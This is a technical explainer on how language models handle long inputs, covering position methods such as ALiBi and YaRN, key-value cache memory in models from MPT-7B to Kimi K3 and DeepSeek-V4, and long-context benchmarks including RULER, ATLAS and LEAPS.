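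Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of ALiBi itself in *CLEX*. They replaced LLaMA-2-7B's rotary embeddings with ALiBi and trained the model on two billion tokens of books in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. Its perplexity rose only from 6.34 at that length to 6.51 at 64,000 tokens. The unmodified LLaMA-2 had a perplexity above 1,000 at 32,000 tokens.

They then fine-tuned the ALiBi model to follow instructions and tested it on practical tasks with a 16,000-token window. They ran the same tasks on Baichuan-13B, a Chinese model that had used ALiBi from the start, and on LLaMA-2 with CLEX, their own method for adjusting rotary embeddings. All three models had been trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The last column shows results for the ordinary chat version of LLaMA-2, for which they cut long inputs to 4,000 tokens. Higher scores are better.

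| Task | LLaMA-2 with ALiBi | Baichuan-13B | LLaMA-2 with CLEX | LLaMA-2 chat, shortened input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a story | 0.04 | 0.07 | 18.1 | 18.7 |
| Finding a described passage in English | 1.3 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| Summarising government reports | 5.3 | 6.8 | 32.5 | 27.3 |
| Completing code from one file | 46.7 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 52.4 |
| Completing code from several files | 18.5 | 16.6 | 56.9 | 43.8 |

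Chen and colleagues blame ALiBi's emphasis on nearby text, which helps with next-token prediction but restricts access to distant information. The code results fit that explanation. The ALiBi models did fairly well at completing code from one file, where the preceding lines often suffice, and much worse when the task required information from other files.

The ALiBi models probably had another problem besides losing access to distant text. The chat model never saw most of a long story, yet it scored 18.7 on questions about it, while the ALiBi models scored almost nothing. A model that only ignored distant text should have come closer to the chat model's score. The near-zero scores suggest that the ALiBi models had stopped producing usable answers, which the perplexity figures did not show.

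The comparison is limited evidence against ALiBi. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and LLaMA-2 had only two billion tokens to learn ALiBi, far fewer than it had to learn rotary embeddings during pretraining. Baichuan's equally poor scores make the second point less important. All the ALiBi results also come from models running at up to four times their training length, so they do not show that ALiBi fails within that length.

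### Extending the range

Al-Khateeb and colleagues traced MPT's failure to its attention scores. Beyond the training length, ALiBi's penalties push the scores of the most distant tokens lower than any that occurred in training. To correct this, they used position interpolation, which other researchers had developed for rotary embeddings. It scales the distances in a long input down to the range covered in training. For ALiBi, this means multiplying every slope by *L*/*L*′, where *L* is the training length and *L*′ is the length of the new input.

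For example, when MPT-7B-8K receives 16,384 tokens, twice its training length, the program halves the slopes, so the gentlest becomes 1/512 instead of 1/256. A token 16,000 places back then loses 31 points, as many as a token 8,000 places back lost in training. Inputs within the training length keep the original slopes.

Without further training, this raised the input length MPT-7B-8K could handle from between 9,000 and 10,000 tokens to at least 16,000, the longest input tested. MPT-7B's limit rose from between 2,500 and 3,000 tokens to about 4,000, close to the length in MosaicML's example.

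These are again perplexity figures, and the Cerebras researchers did not test MPT on practical tasks. They tested their own three-billion-parameter model, BTLM-3B-8K, on summarizing documents up to 16,384 tokens long. They used ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, on a scale of 0 to 100. Interpolation raised the score from 7.3 to 16.6 for meeting transcripts and from 8.1 to 14.7 for government reports. It also made the model better at retrieving facts from long texts, although accuracy at finding a number on a particular line still fell as the text grew.

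Even the improved summaries were poor. In Ma and colleagues' tests on reports of 5,000 to 11,000 tokens from the same collection, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored between 25 and 39 with the techniques that kept it working. That model is larger and fine-tuned for conversation, so the comparison is only rough.

Further training extended MPT by more than interpolation did. In the Cerebras test, the extra training that turned MPT-7B into MPT-7B-8K raised the working length from at most 3,000 tokens to at least 9,000. That training used half as many tokens as the original pretraining, while interpolation needed no training. The two methods can be combined, as the 16,000-token result for MPT-7B-8K shows. Al-Khateeb and colleagues suggested fine-tuning an interpolated model on longer texts, but did not try it.

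### Falcon's choice and ALiBi's decline

Before settling the design of its Falcon models, released in 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi compared ALiBi with rotary embeddings on small models. It found only a limited advantage for rotary embeddings, and used them. This is consistent with the larger 2021 experiment, in which ALiBi and sine-wave vectors performed almost equally well when inputs did not exceed the training length. Extrapolation is a less important reason to choose a position method if the developer plans to train at the full target length.

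Most other developers also chose rotary embeddings. Chen and colleagues already described them in 2023 as the prevailing method in open models, and Databricks used them in DBRX, the model it released after MPT. Rotary models extrapolate badly without adjustment, but developers found they could rescale the rotations and then train briefly on longer text, which removed much of ALiBi's original advantage. In 2026 ALiBi is uncommon in new large language models, and people are most likely to encounter it in older ones such as MPT and Baichuan-13B.

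## Memory costs and the designs that took open models to a million tokens

A model's position method determines whether it can use distant tokens, but long inputs also require more computation and memory. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the length, so going from 2,048 tokens to 65,536 multiplies it by 32², or 1,024. The keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens grow only in proportion to length, so the same increase multiplies them by 32.

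### Arithmetic and memory in MPT-7B

MPT-7B has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. To process one token, it does roughly one multiplication for each of its 6.7 billion weights. In every layer, attention also needs 4,096 multiplications to score each earlier token and 4,096 more to add in that token's value, which comes to about 262,000 per earlier token over all the layers. With 2,000 earlier tokens, attention adds about 8% to the other arithmetic. It equals the other arithmetic at about 25,000 tokens and is about 40 times as much at a million.

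The memory cost comes from writing. Each new token's query needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These never change, so the program computes them once and keeps them in the key-value cache, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. For MPT-7B the size of the cache is

2 × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes per token

where the first 2 counts the key and the value, and each number takes two bytes. That is half a mebibyte (MiB), the binary version of a megabyte. At 65,536 tokens the cache takes up 32 GiB, or 34 ordinary gigabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the weights. One large processor of 2023, with 80 gigabytes of memory, could hold both. At 1,048,576 tokens, the usual meaning of "a million", the cache would be 512 GiB, or 550 gigabytes, and would fill seven such processors.

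Users of the same server can share one copy of the weights, but each document needs its own cache. The program also has to read the whole cache for every token it generates, so a large cache slows generation even when it fits in memory.

### What FlashAttention saves

A simple attention program stores a table with a score for every pair of tokens, then converts the scores into weights. At 65,536 tokens, the table has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 8.6 gigabytes for each of the 32 attention heads in an MPT-7B layer.

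FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, gets the same result without storing the table. It loads a small block of queries, keys and values into the processor's fast internal memory, computes their scores, adds the results to a running sum and discards the scores. Each share depends on a total over all the tokens, but the program can compute that total block by block. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The program can add the last two in one block and the first in another, then divide by 11.11 at the end. It also tracks the highest score so far and rescales the sum when it finds a higher one, which prevents the exponentials from becoming too large to store.

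FlashAttention's output is exact apart from rounding, and the extra memory it needs grows only in proportion to length. It is also faster because it avoids moving the full table of attention scores in and out of main memory, which used to take longer than the arithmetic. MosaicML used FlashAttention in MPT. However, the program still compares every pair of tokens, so the 1,024-fold increase in comparisons remains, and the key-value cache is as large as before.

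Adding up partial results also lets several processors divide one long text. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a setup in which each of eight processors caches every eighth token. Each computes attention over its own tokens, and one exchange per layer merges the results exactly. The same hardware holds about 7.9 times as much text as when every processor keeps a full copy of the cache.

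### Stretching rotary embeddings

Rotary position embedding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It rotates each point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model takes the dot product of a query and a key, the effect of the rotation depends only on the difference between their angles, which is determined by the distance between the tokens.

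The pairs rotate at different speeds. In LLaMA-2-7B, the fastest turns by 57 degrees per token, while the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle. Meta trained the model on sequences of 4,096 tokens, over which the slowest pair turns by 27 degrees. For two tokens 16,384 places apart, that pair's angles differ by 108 degrees, a difference that never occurred in training.

Meta researchers published position interpolation for rotary embeddings in 2023, before Al-Khateeb and colleagues adapted it to ALiBi. To extend LLaMA-2 to 16,384 tokens, the method divides every position by four, so the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions still turns by no more than 27 degrees over the full context. But the fastest pair then turns by only 14 degrees per token, which makes the order of neighbouring words harder to distinguish.

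YaRN, from Peng and colleagues later that year, slows each pair by an amount that depends on its speed. The fastest pair completes 652 circles in 4,096 tokens, so training has already covered every angle it can take, and YaRN does not change its speed. It slows the slowest pair by the full factor of four and the intermediate pairs by smaller amounts. Over 16,384 tokens, the fastest pair still turns 57 degrees per token, and the slowest stays within 27 degrees in total.

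Another option is to raise the constant that sets all the speeds, which slows the slow pairs much more than the fast ones. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses both approaches. Its developer trained it at 128,000 tokens with a higher constant, then ran it at 256,000 by increasing the YaRN factor.

Rescaling gives the model familiar angles, but the model still has to learn to use distant text. Training on 4,096-token examples never rewards it for using something 100,000 tokens back, because no example is that long. In longer text, more tokens also compete for attention. If the right token scores 10 points higher than every other token, it gets 84% of the attention among 4,096 others but only 2% among a million. YaRN widens the gaps between scores slightly to compensate, but the model still needs practice on long documents to learn to separate the right passage from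 the others. Both methods therefore usually include a short period of fine-tuning on longer text.

### Ways to shrink the cache

**Shared keys and values.** In MPT-7B, every attention head stores its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, proposed at Google in 2019, all the heads in a layer share one set. Falcon-7B, released in the same year as MPT-7B and with the same number of layers, uses this method. It stores one key and one value of 64 numbers each per layer, so its cache takes up 8,192 bytes per token, a sixty-fourth of MPT-7B's. Each head computes its own queries, but all the heads in a layer use the same keys and values, which tends to make the model slightly worse. As a compromise, many later models give each group of heads its own set.

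DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. The model stores one short vector per token in each layer and reconstructs every head's key and value from it. In Kimi K3, each vector has 576 numbers and takes up 1,152 bytes. Separate keys and values for the model's 96 heads would take up 49,152 bytes, about 43 times as much, according to codepointer. The compression requires extra arithmetic, and the heads lose any information the short vector cannot hold.

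A sliding-window layer keeps only the most recent tokens' keys and values, so its cache stops growing. Information from earlier tokens can reach it only through intermediate tokens, as in ALiBi's steepest heads. Designers therefore usually combine these layers with some that cover the whole text.

With sparse attention, the model keeps the whole cache but reads only a small part of it for each new token. DeepSeek's version uses the indexer, a small scoring network that needs little compute, to rate all the earlier entries and pass the highest-scoring ones to the main attention calculation. This saves arithmetic and memory traffic but not storage. If the indexer scores the relevant clause in a contract too low, the main calculation cannot recover it in that layer.

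Linear-attention and state-space layers replace the growing list of keys and values with a summary of constant size. In linear attention, this summary is a matrix of running sums. For each token, the layer multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value and adds the products to the matrix. It reads from the matrix by multiplying it by a query. A head with 128-number keys and values stores 16,384 sums, whether the text has ten tokens or a million, and the work per token is also constant.

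The drawback is that the entries mix. Suppose each key has two numbers, and the model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0), then 10 under the similar key (0.6, 0.8). A query of (1, 0) matches the first key fully and the second by 0.6, so the layer returns 5 + 6 = 11 instead of 5. Newer designs use the delta rule, which first computes what the matrix already returns for the new key, here 3, and adds only the missing 7. The second key then returns 10, but the first returns 9.2 instead of 5. Ordinary attention keeps the entries separate and can give nearly all its weight to the better match.

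Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, measured this weakness in very small models. A model with a fixed state of 64 numbers failed at exact retrieval 99.4% of the time. With one layer of full attention added, it made no errors. The extra layer also gave the model more memory, so the comparison was unequal, but the result does explain why designers keep some attention layers. They also argue that fixed-size states do more than save memory. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, a recurrent layer can follow some long chains of changes that a model with a fixed number of attention layers and no recurrence cannot.

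### Falcon-H1: both kinds of memory in every layer

In May 2025 the Technology Innovation Institute, which made the original Falcon models, released Falcon-H1 in sizes from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. The larger versions accept up to 256,000 tokens. Each layer runs attention heads and state-space heads in parallel on the same input and combines their outputs, so it has both an exact record of the text and a running summary.

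The state-space heads do not shrink the cache by themselves, because every layer still has attention. They do allow the attention part to be small. According to the model's technical report, the institute's experiments favoured giving state-space heads twice as much of each layer's width as attention heads. The 7-billion-parameter version has 44 layers, each with two shared sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, so its cache is

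2 × 44 layers × 2 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 45,056 bytes per token

At 262,144 tokens, the key-value cache takes 12 gigabytes and the fixed states add about 70 megabytes. MPT-7B would need 137 gigabytes for its cache at the same length. The number of comparisons in each attention head still grows with the square of the length of the text.

Falcon-H1 uses rotary embeddings with a base of 100 billion instead of the usual 10,000. The slowest pairs of dimensions therefore barely rotate, even over 256,000 tokens, and the model can reach that length without rescaling.

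### DeepSeek-V4: compressing the text itself

Latent compression shortens the vector stored for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that also reduces the number of stored vectors, by combining those of neighbouring tokens. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token. It alternates between two main kinds of attention layer.

The first kind, compressed sparse attention, stores one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the tokens, and also draws on the previous group to make the boundaries between groups less abrupt. An indexer then selects the entries to read, up to 1,024 according to the reference page *DeepSeek V4* (2026). At a million tokens, the layer therefore reads at most 1,024 of its 262,144 entries.

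The second kind, heavily compressed attention, stores one entry for every 128 tokens, or about 8,000 for a million-token text, which is few enough for the layer to read them all each time. This gives the model a coarse view of the whole document, while the sparse layers supply more detail from selected places.

Both kinds of layer also keep a sliding window of recent, uncompressed entries, because each token's immediate neighbours must be available in full. Outside that window, these layers keep no separate record of individual tokens, so the model has to recover an exact figure or name from an entry that also represents other tokens.

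At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token and 10% as much cache as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. According to DeepSeek, V4's cache is also about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design that has eight shared sets of keys and values per layer. With V4-Pro's 61 layers, that design would need 262 gigabytes at a million tokens, so V4-Pro needs about 5. Part of the saving comes from storing most numbers in one byte instead of two.

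### Kimi K3: a few layers that keep everything

Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for each token. The model card lists 93 attention layers and a context of 1,048,576 tokens. Of these layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, and 24 use latent attention over the whole text. The layers mostly repeat a pattern of three linear layers followed by one latent layer.

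Kimi Delta Attention adds controlled forgetting to the delta rule. Each of the 128 rows in a head's matrix fades at its own rate, and the model sets new rates for every token. One row can hold information from the start of a document while another may lose most of its contents within a few tokens. The model can also use the fading to tell which information is recent, and codepointer notes that this allowed Moonshot to leave position encoding out of the latent-attention layers. K3 therefore has no rotary angles to rescale for longer inputs, and Moonshot trained it at a context length of a million tokens.

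Only the 24 latent layers have a cache that grows with the text, by 27,648 bytes per token. At full length it reaches 29 gigabytes, compared with 112 if all 93 layers used latent attention. The linear layers add a fixed 232 megabytes, assuming two bytes per number, so the mixed design uses more memory than the all-latent one for texts below about 2,900 tokens. LMSYS reports about 54 megabytes for the linear layers on each of eight processors, or about 430 in total, which is consistent with four-byte storage.

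A fixed state also makes it harder to reuse earlier processing. If several users ask about the same contract, a server can normally process it once and reuse the cache. If a later document matches only the first half of the contract, the server can keep just that half of the cache. A linear-attention layer overwrites its state at every token and cannot recover earlier states, so the server has to save copies at intervals and restart from the nearest usable one. This is worth doing because reuse is much cheaper. According to Kimi (2026), Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, but $0.30 per million for cached ones. A second question about a 500,000-token file would therefore cost $0.15 for the file instead of $1.50.

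At a million tokens, MPT-7B's cache would be about 40 times the size of its weights, whereas K3's is only about a fiftieth the size, because K3's weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes even at roughly half a byte each. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more processors, so an organisation that wants to keep its documents in-house may find the weights a bigger obstacle than the context.

### How the techniques spread

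Most of these designs combine methods from other laboratories' papers. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) traces latent attention to DeepSeek-V2, and both Kimi K3 and A.X K2 now use it. Falcon-H1's state-space heads are based on Mamba-2, which Tri Dao, the lead author of FlashAttention, developed with Albert Gu. DeepSeek-V4 shares keys and values in the way Google proposed in 2019.

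Kimi Delta Attention refines Gated DeltaNet, a design from researchers at MIT and Nvidia that fades the whole matrix at one rate. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that K3's method reduces to the older one if all the rates are equal. Moonshot first tried the new method in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model released in October 2025. On three small memory tasks, Kimi Delta Attention did at least as well as Gated DeltaNet at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and it learned two of the tasks in about a third as many training steps.

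DeepSeek has borrowed from Moonshot in turn, adopting its changes to Muon, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training.

Shared code speeds up this exchange. The public library flash-linear-attention includes a reference version of Kimi Delta Attention that performs the calculation for each token in three lines. Moonshot gave vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the code for reusing cached text. It also worked with LMSYS and Nvidia so that a second program, SGLang, could run K3 on the day the weights came out. By contrast, Hugging Face's library added built-in support for MPT more than two months after the model's release.

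A laboratory cannot put a new kind of attention into an existing model by changing the code alone. The model's weights were trained for the old design, so the change usually requires a new pretraining run or at least lengthy further training. People who cannot afford that training benefit mainly from being able to run the finished models.

### Since Kimi K3

Later open-weight releases have mostly kept the million-token limit and reduced the memory and computation needed to reach it. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model whose main cache uses 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of its predecessor's. The model shares cached entries across several layers and stores them as four-bit numbers. It also builds the cache for the upper half of its layers directly from the output of the lower half, so most of the input never has to pass through the upper half. This idea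 came from YOCO, a 2024 design. Each new token takes only a quarter more arithmetic with a million tokens of context than with 4,000.

DeepSeek says these shortcuts reduce quality only slightly, but that is its own assessment. The table leaves out the fixed-size parts of each model's memory.

| Model | Context in tokens | Cache per token | Cache at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B-StoryWriter | 65,536 | 524,288 bytes | 34 GB |
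| Falcon-H1-7B | 262,144 | 45,056 bytes | 12 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 million | about 5,000 bytes | about 5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 1 million | 27,648 bytes | 29 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 million | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB |

Tencent's Hy4 also has a million-token window, as TechNode reported on 20 November in *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Among the 178 models in Inferse's catalogue *Open-Weight Models in 2026*, Meta's older Llama 4 Scout has the longest window, at 1.3 million tokens. Meta advertised 10 million when it released Scout in April 2025, but had trained it at a context length of 256,000, so the advertised figure relied on extrapolation.

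Some newer models are also much smaller. TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026) describes a model for regulated industries that want to run it on their own premises. Kolibri has 78 billion parameters and uses 3.5 billion for each token. At two bytes each, its weights would take up about 156 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with a few large processors.

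## How well models use long inputs when tested

A model that accepts a million tokens may still miss most of what is in them. The best-known check is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. He inserted a sentence about San Francisco (the needle) into a long series of Paul Graham's essays (the haystack) and asked a question that only the added sentence could answer. Testers repeat this with many input lengths and needle positions, and count the correct answers.

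A perfect score on a needle-in-a-haystack test is weak evidence that a model understands long documents. The needle is unrelated to the essays around it and usually shares its main words with the question, so the model can find it with one strong attention match. The model never has to choose between similar statements or combine distant ones. In real use, a contract with five amendments may give five different notice periods, and the reader needs the one in force.

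### RULER and effective context length

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Nvidia, made the test harder with 13 tasks that a program can generate at any length. Some add decoy needles or require the model to find several needles at once. In variable tracking, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through the text, and the model must list every variable that equals 12345. In other tasks, the model must find the most common words in a long list, or answer a question using a passage placed among unrelated ones.

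Models that almost always found a single fact hidden in a long text did much worse on harder tests. Yi-34B, a Chinese open-weight model with an advertised window of 200,000 tokens, lost accuracy steadily as the researchers added decoys. When they asked it for the most common words in a 128,000-token list, over 80% of its output was copied from the worked example in the prompt. A small Mistral model sometimes answered "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but were not the words it had been asked to count.

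Hsieh and colleagues also measured each model's effective length, the longest input on which it averaged more than 85.6% across the tasks. They chose that pass mark because the older Llama-2-7B scored 85.6% on 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten passed at 32,000.

| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | Score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
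| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 66.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1 million | 64,000 | 83.1% |
| Gradient AI's extended Llama 3 70B | 1 million | 16,000 | 72.1% |
| DBRX | 32,000 | 8,000 | 0% |
| LWM-7B | 1 million | under 4,000 | 65.0% |

Databricks' DBRX scored 93.8% at 8,000 tokens, 83.6% at 16,000 and 63.1% at 32,000. It scored zero on an input four times the size of its window. A pass mark of 83% would have doubled its effective length to 16,000 tokens. LWM-7B kept most of its accuracy up to 128,000 tokens, but it started just below the pass mark and so has almost no effective length. An effective length is therefore meaningful only together with the task and the pass mark.

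By 2026 RULER had become too easy for the strongest models, and researchers now mostly use parts of it to measure simple recall. No single test has replaced it. Newer collections combine harder tasks, such as OpenAI's GraphWalks, in which the model reads a long list of links in a network and must identify the points that can be reached in a given number of steps.

### ATLAS: one score for a range of lengths

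*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tests 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to one million tokens. The researchers are from the Chinese company Meituan and Fudan University. Their 6,438 questions cover eight abilities. Three are basic: retrieving items, aggregating scattered facts and reasoning in several steps, all with everything the model needs in the input. The other five are closer to applications: finding the passages that answer a question, learning to classify from examples, understanding code, remembering a long conversation, and analysing documents in a mixed set of tasks.

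For seven of the abilities, the program measures accuracy at a series of lengths, each double the last, and calculates the area under the resulting curve. It averages the scores at the two ends of each interval, multiplies by the interval's width and divides the total by the whole range. Suppose a model scores 90 at 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens but 60 at 128,000. In thousands of tokens, the calculation is

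(8 × 90 + 16 × 90 + 32 × 90 + 64 × 75) / 120 = 82

An ordinary average of the five scores would be 84. The area is lower because the interval where the model's score fell covers more than half the range. When the range extends to a million tokens, the three longest lengths carry 82% of the weight.

Huang and colleagues then average the abilities within three groups (basic, applied and the mixed set) and combine the groups with a harmonic mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. Group scores of 90, 90 and 30 would give 54, compared with an ordinary average of 70. They test the mixed set only once, with documents at their original lengths, so that part of the score cannot fall as the range grows. The overall figures therefore understate the loss on the tasks that vary in length. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5% overall but 13% on the basic abilities and 12% on the applied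 ones.

On average, models' overall scores were 24.3% lower on inputs of up to a million tokens than on inputs of up to 128,000. Claude's score fell the least, by 8.5%, and GLM-4.7's fell the most, by 60.5% with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Type | Score to 128,000 | Score to 1 million | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
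| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open-weight | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open-weight | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 64.4 | 50.5 | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 63.9 | 46.4 | 27.5% |
| GLM-4.7, no reasoning | Open-weight | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was 6.3 points behind the best proprietary model on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 11.4 points behind over the full range of lengths. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error, which are between one and two points.

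Part of the wider gap comes from the size of the models' context windows. When an input is too long for a model, the test program cuts out the middle, which may contain the answer. GLM-4.7's score dropped from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sudden drops like this reflect both real weakness and inputs that do not fit. Counting both is reasonable when choosing a model for a million-token archive, but misleading when measuring how well a model uses the text it has read.

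DeepSeek-V4-Pro allows a clearer comparison because it accepts a million tokens. The gap by which it trailed Claude Opus 4.6 on the basic abilities still grew from 6.5 points to 20.6, so a larger window alone did not enable it to match the leading proprietary models.

The losses also differed by ability. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 when the range grew, while its score for learning from examples stayed at 98. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell similarly, from 85 to 50, although the model found 89% of the planted facts in the million-token test that Mozilla cites. Two retrieval tests can evidently give very different results for the same model.

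Scores for understanding code fell much less. Models' rankings on code understanding and retrieval were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on the basic abilities and sixth on the applied ones. Retrieval scores are therefore a poor guide for a software team choosing a model to work with a large codebase.

### LEAPS: recall, tracking changes and learning patterns

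Even the harder retrieval tasks have answers somewhere in the text. In *LEAPS*, published in October, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street tested 30 models on two abilities that require answers not found in the text.

The first ability is state tracking, or working out the current state of something after a long series of changes. One task describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and then thousands of swaps between cups. The model has to say where the balls on one table ended up. A patient person could solve this task perfectly with pen and paper. Other tasks involve piles of coins, orders in a market, and files that programmers have edited many times.

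The second is pattern learning, in which the model infers a tendency from many examples and applies it to a new case. It might read hundreds of games by one chess player and predict that player's next move in an unfamiliar position. Longer inputs should make this easier because they contain more examples.

For most of the tasks, Yen and colleagues calculated what a simple guess would score. In the coin task, the guess is that every pile still has its starting number of coins. The table shows results at 128,000 tokens. Because the tasks have different scales, the last two columns give each result's distance, in standard deviations, from the average across all models and lengths.

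| Model | Recall | State tracking | Pattern learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple guesses | – | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 99% | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Kimi Linear, instruction-tuned | 98% | −0.36 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, base model | 98% | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning | 94% | −0.93 | −1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (proprietary) | – | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (proprietary) | – | 1.28 | 1.24 |

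The stronger open-weight models scored above 90% on recall but were mostly near or below the simple guesses on the other two abilities. Gemma 4 was an exception in pattern learning. Kimi Linear did hardly better than guessing on long chains of changes, although its recurrent layers should in theory suit them. Some open-weight models also failed at recall, including GPT-OSS-120B, which scored only 53%.

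The proprietary models did much better at 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens they had nearly perfect recall, but they were often no better than the simple guesses at tracking cups, coins and market orders, and they barely beat the guesses on several forecasting tasks.

This comparison exaggerates the lead of proprietary models over open-weight models in general, because the largest open-weight model in LEAPS has about 120 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. LEAPS is good evidence about models an organisation could run on one server, but much weaker evidence about the best open-weight models.

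### Why reasoning models sometimes did worse

In LEAPS, the reasoning versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron 3 30B, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, scored up to one standard deviation below their base models.

Yen and colleagues read some of the failed attempts and found two common mistakes. In the cup task, Qwen listed the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens at number 817. In a task with market data, GPT-OSS-120B found that the answer matched the last number in two of the examples, treated this as the rule and did not use the rest of the input.

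The test may have been unfair to models that made the first mistake, because the researchers allowed about 16,000 tokens for reasoning and gave no credit for unfinished answers. They therefore repeated some tests with limits from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 made little difference and occasionally made results worse.

A much larger token budget might still have helped. Qwen used about 20 tokens per swap, and a 128,000-token game contains several thousand swaps, so copying them all would take far more than 32,000 tokens. But the question concerned only one of the 100 tables, so Qwen could have skipped about 99% of the swaps, and choosing a wasteful method was its own mistake.

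Another part of the problem is the size of the context window, not reasoning ability. A 128,000-token input plus 16,000 tokens of reasoning exceeds the windows of many of the open-weight models, which Yen and colleagues warn can push scores close to zero. At 64,000 tokens, where this problem doesn't arise, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B was still well behind its base model.

Reasoning improved scores in other tests. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on questions about real documents, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 51.7 to 67.8 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 56.1 to 69.9. Models not trained to reason gained little from being told to think step by step. Llama 3.1 405B improved by 0.6 points, and the 8-billion-parameter version got slightly worse.

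In ATLAS, which used each developer's recommended settings, reasoning models generally lost less of their score on longer inputs. This may be partly because many of the models without reasoning were older or smaller. The three models tested both with and without reasoning all scored higher with it over both length ranges. When the range grew, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5 lost a larger share of their scores with reasoning than without it, while Kimi K2.5 lost a smaller share.

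These results are compatible because reasoning helps when a model can find a few relevant passages and work from them, but fails when the model tries to write out most of a long input. The proprietary models in LEAPS can also reason and had the best results, so training a model to reason does not necessarily damage its use of long texts.

### Large windows and real documents

Chen and colleagues tested 46 models on 1,500 questions about English and Chinese documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, including news, laws, scientific reports and computer code. MiniMax-Text-01 has the largest advertised window in the study, four million tokens, but scored 45.0. DeepSeek-V3-0324, with a window of 128,000, scored 56.7, even though the middle was cut out of the longest documents to make them fit. Neither model had been trained to reason, so the comparison is fairly even. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with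 only four billion parameters and a window of 256,000, scored 45.7.

The test has no documents longer than 256,000 tokens, so it does not measure how well MiniMax handles inputs of millions of tokens, which would not fit in its competitors' windows. The larger window brought no advantage in this test on documents of the size most people use.

LongBench Pro also helps to answer the objection that artificial tests have little to do with real work. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether RULER's tasks predict performance on realistic ones, and they recommend realistic tests where these exist. LEAPS also has an artificial rule against solving its tracking tasks with code, although an AI agent with access to a computer could track the cups exactly with a short program.

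The results on real documents were less worrying. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only slightly, from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. Most other models declined more, and all scored 7 to 11 points lower when a question required evidence from across the document instead of from one part. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was 5.6 points behind Gemini, close to the gap in ATLAS for inputs up to 128,000 tokens. It matched the best proprietary model on the easiest questions and was 6.5 points behind on the hardest.

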